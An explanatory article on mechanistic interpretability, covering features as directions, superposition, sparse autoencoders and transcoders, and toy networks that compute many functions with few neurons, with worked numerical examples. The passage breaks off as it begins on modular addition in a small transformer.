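# Computation Spread over Many Features in Neural Networks, and the Limits of Interpreting It

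## Features, working memory and distributed computation

Distributed computation is computation whose result depends on small contributions from many parts of a neural network at once. It poses a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from the numbers inside a trained network how it produces its outputs. Engineers specify how a network learns, but training sets those numbers, and nobody writes down the steps the network follows. For some behaviours, researchers have found a handful of parts that each have a recognisable job. Other behaviours depend on hundreds or thousands of small contributions, and no single part holds the answer or has an obvious meaning. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety guarantees based on partial understanding may fail unexpectedly.

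### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

The smallest unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with inputs x, weights w and bias b then computes ReLU(w·x + b). The output is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer is a set of neurons working in parallel on the same inputs, and its activation is the vector of their outputs. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

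Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token position. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. MLP layers consist of ordinary neurons and work on one position at a time. Each layer "reads" from the vector by taking weighted sums of its entries and "writes" to it by adding its output. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It serves as the model's working memory.

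Suppose, for example, that the stream has three entries and starts at (0, 0, 0). The first layer adds (1, 0, 0) when the token names a city, and the second adds (0, 1, 0) when the sentence is about weather. The third layer contains a neuron with weights (1, 1, 0) and bias −1. For a sentence about rain in Oslo, the stream is (1, 1, 0) after the second layer, so the neuron outputs ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. If only one of the two properties is present, it outputs 0. When the neuron outputs 1, the third layer adds (0, 0, 1), meaning "weather in a city". The stream is then (1, 1, 1), and later layers can still use the first two entries.

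*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares such a model to a straight-line program, in which each layer sets some components and can read everything that earlier layers set. The comparison is limited because a layer reads only the current sum, as *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out. Layer 30 can use what layer 3 wrote only if that information has survived every addition in between.

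Space in the stream is also scarce. Elhage and colleagues compare its dimensions to memory or bandwidth because information stays in a set of dimensions until some layer deletes it. They saw hints that some neurons and heads delete information by reading a value and writing back its negative. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

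### Features as directions

In the Oslo example, each property had its own entry. There is no reason to expect this in a real residual stream, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would change the entries without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space instead of single entries. Neurons inside an MLP layer are more likely to have individual meanings, since the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

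A feature is a property that the network represents. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect behaviour related to that concept. Researchers usually model each feature as a direction wᵢ in activation space, with a strength fᵢ that varies from input to input, so an activation vector is approximately the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … over all features. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares the directions to sliders that attention heads and MLP layers move as a token passes through the network.

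Treating each feature as a single direction is an approximation that holds in some settings. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that some quantities in trained language models vary along curved surfaces, or feature manifolds, and that some concepts take up several dimensions. Finding one direction that affects a behaviour also does not rule out other structures that affect it. For example, researchers can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests by steering it along a single direction, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures for refusal may exist unnoticed.

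### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to compress five features x into two dimensions, where at most two directions can be perpendicular, and then reconstruct them. The network computes h = Wx and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of W are the five feature directions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it kept all five, and if the features were equally important, their directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

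The leakage follows from the angles between the directions. We take each direction to have length 1. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Non-neighbours are 144 degrees apart, so their dot product is about −0.81. The table gives the five readouts Wᵀh, before bias and ReLU, for three inputs whose active features have value 1.

| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
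|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, 31% of its value leaks into each neighbour's readout. This error is called interference. The ReLU alone removes the negative readouts. A bias of −0.31 removes the positive leak but also cuts feature 1's readout from 1 to 0.69. The trained network compensates by lengthening its feature directions. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1's readout returns to 1 and the others stay at zero.

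The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Their vectors partly cancel, and their sum points towards feature 2. After the bias and the ReLU, the output shows feature 2, which is absent, but not features 1 and 3, which are present. Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs, and two or more on only about 2%.

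For a fixed tolerance of overlap, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Recovering combinations of features is harder than fitting their directions in, and the width required depends on the method. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as k², while a slower procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width roughly proportional to k.

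Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular, so the features do not interfere. In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, though a well-supported one. It is also primarily about how networks store features, and computing new values from features that share dimensions makes further demands on a network.

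### Three meanings of "distributed"

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted local and distributed representations. A local representation uses one unit for each thing. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. Olah (2023), in a note also titled *Distributed Representations*, argues that this definition conflates two ideas, and separates them with examples that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989.

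Thorpe's examples concern coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, making sixteen objects, and neurons that are either on or off. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object, such as the green square or the red circle. What Thorpe calls a semi-local code uses eight, four for colours and four for shapes, and a green square switches on two of them. A dense code uses only four neurons, because they have sixteen on-off patterns and each pattern can represent one object. No neuron in the dense code represents anything by itself. Thorpe's fourth code, the semi-distributed code, combines these approaches. For example, neurons A and B together represent green, and neurons D and E together represent square.

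In the dense code, one feature, such as "green square", is spread across several neurons, which is the extreme case of superposition. The semi-local code describes one object by several features, each with its own neuron. Olah calls this composition. It makes the network easier to understand, because someone who learns eight meanings can work out sixteen objects. The two strategies draw on the same limited capacity, since m on-off neurons can represent either m features that combine freely or up to 2ᵐ items that never combine. A network can mix the strategies when features combine only a few at a time, which is the sparsity that the pentagon relied on.

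The codes also differ in what a later neuron can compute from them. Suppose a neuron fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and it should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. This is easy with the local code but impossible with the semi-local code, where the sums for black circles and white triangles add up to the same total as the sums for black triangles and white circles. The first two sums therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the other two are below it. The network needs additional neurons to compute the result in steps.

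Both of Olah's ideas are about how a network represents things, but computation can also be distributed, when one operation needs many features acting together. For example, a hundred features might each add 0.1 to the score of the right answer, and add or subtract 0.1 at random from the score of a wrong one. The right answer then gains 10 points, while the wrong one typically ends up within a point or two of zero. Hinton and colleagues described the same arithmetic in how networks store memories, where tiny changes to many weights add up for the intended pattern and mostly cancel for unrelated ones. They called this a conspiracy effect.

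A distributed computation does not require distributed features, since each feature in the hundred-feature sum could have its own neuron. A single feature spread across a thousand neurons might also determine an answer by itself. Hinton and colleagues warned that even a person who has set every connection in a network by hand can wrongly believe they understand it, if its behavior depends on the entire pattern of interacting influences. This warning applies to the hundred-feature sum too.

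### Tools for taking a network apart

Most of the tools serve to find a circuit, a subset of the network's parts, with their connections, that accounts for a given behaviour.

Ablation removes part of a model, by replacing that part's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, and measures what changes. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly before the ablation and 30% after, the part has a necessity score of 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. A small effect is hard to interpret. Ablating one of the hundred features above lowers the right answer's score from 10 to 9.9 and leaves the answer unchanged, although the hundred together are the entire mechanism. The effect can also be small because a second pathway does the same job, which hides the importance of the first.

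Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model's score for "Italy" minus its score for "France" is −4 points on a prompt about Paris and +4 on the same prompt about Rome. The researcher runs the Paris prompt but inserts, at one place, the activation from the Rome run. If the difference rises to +2, the patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. This is evidence that the activation carries much of what distinguishes the two prompts. The figure can exceed 100% or fall below zero, since other parts of the network may have opposing effects.

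Faithfulness scores measure how well an explanation matches what the network does. Researchers commonly keep the proposed circuit, ablate everything outside it and measure the share of the original performance that remains. The result depends on what replaces the ablated parts, and Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with results from random sets of parts of the same size as the circuit. They say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. The parts left out may handle unusual inputs or provide backup.

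A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler model used to find the features themselves. It learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Its encoder gives each feature a strength fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ), and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a constant plus the sum of fᵢwᵢ. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Their largest list had about 34 million features, of which 65% never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features included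 one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for errors in code and for deception, and turning some of them up or down changed the model's output in the expected way.

Templeton and colleagues also state that their list of features is incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether those features capture the model's computation. Later work by Shi and colleagues cites experiments in which autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score is weak evidence that the listed features are the ones the network itself uses.

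A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but not how a layer produced them. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, also using a few active features from a long list. Each feature then has a condition that activates it and an effect on the output, and researchers can trace which features feed which. A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature write to several later layers. Because a transcoder only approximates the original layer, a circuit traced through it may cover only part of what the model does. The tracing also usually takes the attention patterns as given.

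### A list of features and their connections

These tools are based on an idea of what a finished explanation would look like. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its instructions and the activations as its memory. A program has far too many possible inputs to try them all, but its code is a finite description that covers every one. To understand the code, a reverse engineer has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one represents. The line y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Olah argues that understanding a network likewise requires splitting its activations into pieces that people can understand independently. Each weight would then connect two understandable features, and a full list of the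 features and their connections would describe the network.

The hundred-feature sum suggests where this could go wrong, since a list may be complete and still too long to tell anyone much. How well the picture holds is a matter for evidence, and the evidence comes in different strengths. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

- the activations carry some information about it;
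- a specified kind of decoder can read its value accurately;
- researchers have found its actual direction;
- a reconstruction can stand in for the original activations without changing what the model does;
- intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the proposed route;
- the account correctly predicts the results of interventions that nobody used in building it.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a value may be easy to read from the activations even though the network never uses it.

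Four questions bring out how far a particular computation fits the picture, and they apply as well to a network of fifty neurons as to a production language model:

1. How many units take part?
2. Can a person understand each unit alone?
3. Does a short rule cover all of them together?
4. How much of the behaviour does the account recover?

One well-known circuit is relatively easy to interpret. Given the sequence A B C A B, many transformers predict C. In small models with two attention layers and no MLP layers, two kinds of attention head are sufficient to produce this behaviour. A previous-token head writes a record of each token into the position after it, so the position of C holds the information "B came before". An induction head at the final B then attends to the position with that record and copies C. The circuit involves few units, each with a function that a person can state, and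 one rule describes what they do together: find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In larger models, according to Barez and colleagues, the principle still holds but the mechanism becomes more complex.

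## A hundred functions computed by fifty neurons

The pentagon network stored five features in two dimensions and output them unchanged. A useful network also has to compute new values from its features, and each new nonlinear function would ordinarily need its own neuron. Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions than there are neurons by sharing neurons among functions. Researchers showed theoretically that this is possible before they had good examples of it in trained networks. One widely discussed network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but its performance turned out to have another cause. A modified version from July 2026 does appear to compute in superposition, and researchers can describe most of what it does very briefly.

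### Twenty-one ANDs from seven neurons

The "weather in a city" neuron in the Oslo example computed a logical AND. For two inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1, its output was ReLU(x + y − 1). Universal-AND is the task of computing the AND of every pair among m such inputs. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 inputs give 4,950. A network with one neuron per pair would be large but easy to understand, because every neuron would have an obvious meaning.

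In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that far fewer neurons can be enough if only a few inputs are active at once. In their construction, each neuron receives a subset of the inputs, again with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. It therefore outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. To read off the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both inputs.

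A small example with seven inputs and seven neurons shows the arithmetic. The subsets below are chosen, rather than drawn at random, so that every pair of inputs appears together in exactly two subsets.

| Neuron | Inputs in its subset | Output when 1 and 2 are active | Output when 1, 2 and 4 are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |
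| D | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 1 | 2 |

Inputs 1 and 2 share neurons F and G. When only these two inputs are active, the readout for their AND is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Inputs 1 and 4 share E and G, so their readout is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, although it should be 0 because input 4 is off. Of the 20 pairs that should read 0, ten read 0.5 and ten read 0. A threshold of 0.75 gives the right answer for all 21 pairs, whichever two inputs are active. The seven neurons together compute 21 functions, and no neuron computes any of them alone.

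The scheme fails when a third input is active. When inputs 1, 2 and 4 are active, the readout for inputs 1 and 7, which share D and G, is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. This is the same readout as before for a pair whose inputs were both active, even though input 7 is off.

Wider networks can handle more active inputs because the leaks become rarer. Hänni and colleagues connect each input to each of d neurons at random, with probability p = (log m)²/√d. Any pair of inputs then shares about (log m)⁴ neurons, and a third input connects to a fraction p of those. In the seven-neuron example that fraction was usually one half, but it shrinks as d grows. For a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error ε, the proof requires about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons.

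The required number of neurons grows very slowly with m, but it is large even when m is small. With natural logarithms, constant factors of one and an error as large as 1, the formula gives about 200,000 neurons for 100 inputs, while using one neuron per pair of inputs would take 4,950. The formula's number falls below the pairwise number only above around 10,000 inputs. The theorem describes how the requirement grows and does not give a practical design for a small network.

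It also assumes that each input arrives on its own line. In the middle of a real network, the inputs would probably be in superposition themselves, which adds noise from the start. The main construction for this case needs about m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors, and a theorem in Hänni and colleagues lowers this to about √m for a single layer. The m^(2/3) figure matters more for deep networks, where the errors of one layer become inputs to the next. To stop these errors from building up, the construction alternates computing layers with error-correction layers, which reduce the interference in the features. This works because the features are Boolean, so a value of 0.9 must stand for a 1. A network about m^(2/3) neurons wide can then run almost any Boolean circuit with m gates per layer, at twice the circuit's depth, as long as few gates are on at any time.

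Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, before any training. A researcher can therefore read these values even though nothing in the network uses them, and Hänni and colleagues suggest caution about how many of the features that sparse autoencoders find are in use.

Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the idea in 2024 from AND gates to whole circuits, by packing many small networks into one large one. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected some of their error calculations for several layers, using a slightly different construction. If the large network has D neurons per layer, each small network has d, and at most z small networks run at once, then about D²/(z²d²) small networks fit, up to logarithmic factors. With D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 2, that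 is roughly 2,500 small networks, whereas only 100 would fit if each had its own neurons. Each small-network neuron is copied onto several neurons of the large network, and any two neurons from different small networks share at most one of them.

Most of the error in this construction arises when activity from the running circuits leaks into idle ones, then returns to the running circuits as noise in the next layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq point out that the largest errors therefore appear only from the second layer onwards. Training a network with one computing layer does not test whether it can deal with these errors.

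### How small such a network can be

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds on how many neurons and parameters this sharing requires. For a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logical operations, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. They also constructed networks for pairwise AND that come close to these bounds, with about √m′ log m′ neurons and m′(log m′)² parameters. Merely representing m′ features can take as few as log m′ neurons, exponentially fewer than computing with them requires.

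A task such as putting m′ features into a prescribed order shows why. There are m′! possible orders, and a network needs different parameters for each. Specifying one of them takes about m′ log m′ bits, so if each parameter holds a limited number of bits, the number of parameters has to grow at that rate. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, so the number of neurons has to grow as the square root of the number of parameters.

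This is compatible with the small number of neurons in the universal-AND construction. Universal-AND is a single fixed task, so the network does not have to specify which of many tasks it performs. Hänni and colleagues also do not count the readout weights, even though those weights pick out one AND from another.

A network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit conclude that sparsifying a model (removing its weights) or distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it) beyond some limit loses some of what it can compute. The same counting argument limits how short an explanation can be. For most tasks in the class, a complete description needs about m′ log m′ bits in any language, including English. A particular network can have a shorter description only if the functions it computes, or the way it computes them, follow some pattern.

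### What training finds instead

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) provides some evidence that it can. The researchers trained small networks on Boolean formulas. When a formula contained the AND of two inputs, those inputs tended to have positive weights into the same set of neurons. Such shared codes appeared much more often than by chance, and the researchers could decode several networks completely from the signs of their weights, without running them. As the formulas grew, the codes no longer fitted into the available neurons and accuracy broke down, and the networks did not seem to have another method.

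Training on universal-AND itself gave a different result. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks with 100 inputs, three active at a time, and typically 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, 4,950 in all. In the theoretical construction most weights are zero, but in these networks every neuron had a substantial weight from every input and contributed to every output. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value.

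For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights on those two inputs. The table shows what each class outputs with a bias of 0.05 when all the other inputs are off.

| Inputs | Both weights 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
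| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Other combinations of the same four columns give other logical functions. The other active inputs add error to these values, but the positive and negative weights nearly balance on average, and the readout averages over hundreds of neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error grows as s²/d for s active inputs and d neurons. In the sparse construction, the readout averages over only the few neurons connected to both inputs.

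Newgas found this circuit even when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own. It stopped forming when inputs were less sparse. From about ten active inputs out of 100, particularly in narrow networks, training sometimes produced a crude substitute that added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4. The set-up was also favorable in some ways, since the inputs were not in superposition and the readout had as many weights as it needed. Still, the circuit is a clear case of a distributed computation with a short description. Its neurons can't usefully be interpreted one at a time, because each belongs to one of four classes for each of 4,950 pairs, but the four-column table explains them all.

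### The compressed-computation model

The best-known toy model in this area has the simpler task of computing the ReLU of each of 100 input numbers with a single layer of 50 neurons. Each input is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the model in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) as a test case for parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's weights into simpler components.

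An obvious strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and output zero for the other 50. When one of these other inputs is active, it is negative half the time, and zero is then the correct output. When it is positive, the error is the input itself. The expected squared error is therefore ½∫ReLU(x)² dx from −1 to 1, which is 1/6. Averaged over all 100 inputs, half of which have no error, the loss per active input is 1/12, or about 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss and responded similarly to every input, so it appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

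In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (first posted June 2025), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the architecture. The model turns each of the 100 inputs into a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream before the neurons receive it, and later reads the outputs along the same directions. The stream also carries the original inputs past the neurons, and the training target, ReLU(x) + x, includes them. But the random directions are only nearly perpendicular. The dot product of any two is typically about 0.03 in size, so each output picks up a little of every other input.

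The neurons have to make up for these leaks. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the setup is equivalent to a one-layer network with the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the mixing matrix M contains the leaks. The task therefore included an unintended linear function of the inputs, Mx, and a network could lower its loss by fitting it.

They tested this by changing M. With M set to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat 0.0833. When they replaced M with random matrices, the loss fell steadily as the entries grew, until their typical size reached about 0.03. They also took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean targets, to check whether the mixing had only helped training find a solution that would then work without it. The loss went straight back to the naive level.

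How the network uses the mixing is less clear. The neurons' weights lie mostly in the 50 directions that matter most in M. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues built from M alone also beat 0.0833, but they were less sparse than the trained network's weights and did not match its loss. The original comparison is also flawed, because 0.0833 is the loss of the obvious strategy on clean targets, and nobody had worked out what an adjusted version could achieve on mixed ones. The case against computation in superposition rests on the tests with M set to zero, which do not have this problem.

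### Changing the loss

Removing the mixing eliminated the false evidence, but the network still learned only half the functions. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a different result by also training the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of the average square.

This helps because higher powers penalise large errors disproportionately. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.7. Spreading the error barely reduces the total loss under squared error, from 1 to 0.98, but roughly halves it under the fourth power, from 1 to 0.48.

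Their network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and no residual connection. Each input is active with probability 0.02, so two are active on average. The network computed only half the functions when trained with squared error, and its error on the rest was close to that of a network that does nothing. It computed all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. They measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the functions' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the errors are zero and the other half are equal, and squared error gave 0.999. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046, so the even result does not depend on using the fourth power specifically.

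The obvious strategy of computing only 50 functions has a fourth-power loss about 28 times that of the trained network. Adding a constant offset to the neglected outputs lowers the ratio to about 26. These ratios exaggerate the difference in error, since multiplying every error by 2.3 would multiply the loss by 28. Still, the network handles 100 functions evenly with 50 neurons and no mixing term to exploit, and it is hard to see how it could do so without sharing neurons between functions.

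### How the fifty neurons do it

The weights from inputs to neurons fall into two separate groups. Most are around −0.02, and the others are around 0.34. For each input, the neurons with positive weights form its codeword. Every codeword contains 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and every neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

Suppose one input is 0.5 and all others are zero. Each neuron in that input's codeword receives about 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17, and every other neuron receives about −0.01, which the ReLU turns into zero. Only the neurons in the codeword are active, and their outputs are proportional to the input. If the input is −0.5 instead, the neurons in its codeword stay at zero, as they should, because the ReLU of a negative number is zero.

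The output weights, which are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, then estimate the inputs from this pattern. Ignoring the ReLU, many combinations of inputs could produce the same 50 activations, because there are more inputs than neurons. The pseudoinverse gives the combination with the smallest sum of squares. Since codewords overlap little, this is nearly the same as adding up the activations in each codeword and rescaling the total. With codewords of five neurons, the active input's total is 5 × 0.17 = 0.85. The total is 0.17 for a codeword that shares one neuron with the active input's codeword, and zero for one that shares none.

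That leak of one fifth occurs because the functions share neurons, and the network limits it by shrinking all its outputs. When a single input is active and positive, its output is only about 0.81 times what it should be, but the shrinking also reduces the errors on the inactive outputs, of which there are 98 on average.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a swap test to check that codewords identify the inputs. They moved the activations in one input's codeword to another input's codeword, which had the same number of neurons. In every such pair, the largest output was then the second input's. The largest output therefore depends on which neurons are active, not on their particular strengths within the codeword. This is stronger evidence than the pattern in the weights alone, because the codeword explanation also predicts what happens in a state that the network would not normally produce.

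### A description with three numbers

Given the codewords, three numbers are enough to build a close imitation of this 10,000-weight network: one value for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and a scale for the pseudoinverse that serves as the readout. The imitation's loss is 1.13 times the trained network's. If all errors grew by the same proportion, each would be about 3% larger.

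The description must also include the 100 codewords. Specifying one set of five neurons out of 50 takes about 21 bits, so the full list is much longer than the three numbers. But the particular list matters less than its length suggests, because other lists work as well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned codewords with ones they generated, each with five neurons, and compared several variants.

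| Codewords and input weights | Readout | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Trained | 1.00 |
| Learned codewords, every weight fitted separately | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Learned codewords, two weight values | Trained | 1.06 |
| Learned codewords, two weight values | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Generated, neurons used equally, overlaps reduced | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
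| Generated at random, overlaps reduced | Pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Generated, neurons used equally, overlaps left to chance | Pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Generated at random, overlaps left to chance | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |

The best generated codewords do slightly better than the learned ones when both use the three-number description. One can therefore explain the network's performance with a rule that gives each input about five neurons, uses all neurons equally, and keeps the overlaps small and even. But predicting which of this network's neurons will respond to input 37 still requires looking up that input's codeword.

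This answers the four questions about the network fairly well. Each function depends on 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron helps compute about 11 functions, so it has no single meaning. But a short rule covers the whole network and recovers nearly all of its performance. The rule is short partly because the task is uniform. The 100 inputs are statistically identical and each needs the same function, so one input's codeword could be exchanged for another's without loss. Adler and Shavit's counting argument suggests that no rule this short would describe a network that had learned 100 unrelated functions.

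### The remaining gap

The three-number description leaves out some structure that the trained network uses. The large input weights are not all equal, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which is consistent with the network compensating for their heavier load. The number of codewords a neuron belongs to accounts for about 67% of the variation in these weights. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted weights to generated codewords that used every neuron equally, the weights varied almost as much. Load cannot explain the variation in that case, and the researchers do not know its cause.

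The readout also differs slightly from a pseudoinverse. Replacing it with an exact pseudoinverse after training raises the loss by 15%, but a network that uses one throughout training ends up only 5% worse. Most of the 15% therefore seems to come from input weights that had adapted to the original readout. The role of the remaining difference is unclear.

Some measures of the codewords' geometry are poor evidence of what a network has learned. If a network reads F features linearly from d dimensions, the average squared leak between features, relative to the signal, is at least (F − d)/(d(F − 1)). For 100 features and 50 dimensions this is about 0.01, which means a typical leak is 10% of the signal. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained 400 small networks and found that those trained with the fourth-power loss came within 0.02% of this minimum,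 while those trained with squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum. But random directions also come within 0.05% of it, so reaching the minimum does not show that a network has learned a clever arrangement. The measure is an average, whereas the fourth-power loss depends heavily on the worst overlaps, which may be why reducing overlaps helped so much in the table above.

Similar questions remain open about a second trained network. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a one-layer network to receive a few tokens from a large vocabulary, at varying strengths, and give those tokens equal probability and all others none. The network also assigned each token a sparse pattern of neurons. Its hidden layer then flattened the strengths, leaving a record of which neurons belonged to at least one input token's pattern, and the readout favoured tokens whose whole pattern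 was in that record. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set, works the same way. It never misses a member, but it occasionally accepts an outsider whose pattern is covered by the members' patterns. Gibson's network made the same kind of mistake, giving the extra token about as much probability as the genuine ones.

In Gibson's network, the positive input weights and the negative output weights occupied exactly matching positions, which supports this account. But the probabilities were more even than the account predicts, and Gibson calls it incomplete. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, nearly the same questions remain open for both networks: why weights vary within a codeword, why the readout differs from a simple inverse, and why trained versions outperform hand-designed ones. Since the two tasks differ, the cause may be something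 general about how training refines a shared code.

Nobody yet knows whether these findings carry over to larger networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a version with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, and its errors were again spread evenly, but they did not check whether it used codewords. Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters. Both networks have only one hidden layer, so neither would have the errors that Linsefors and Bushnaq expect from the second layer onwards. It is also unknown whether a trained network with more layers would develop something like the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues, or whether its codewords would still be this easy to find if it did.

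## Modular addition in a small transformer

The fifty-neuron network had a short description partly because its hundred functions were interchangeable. A computation can also have a short description because the task has mathematical structure. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Most neurons in the network described below contribute to the answers, yet a one-line trigonometric formula describes nearly all of its output. Even so, researchers have disagreed for years about which algorithm such networks use.

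### The task and the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer to compute a + b mod 113, the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. For example, 50 + 70 = 120, so the answer is 7. The network has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons, and a residual stream of 128 entries. Its input is three tokens (a, b and an equals sign). The tokens are arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50. The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to 1 turns them into probabilities.

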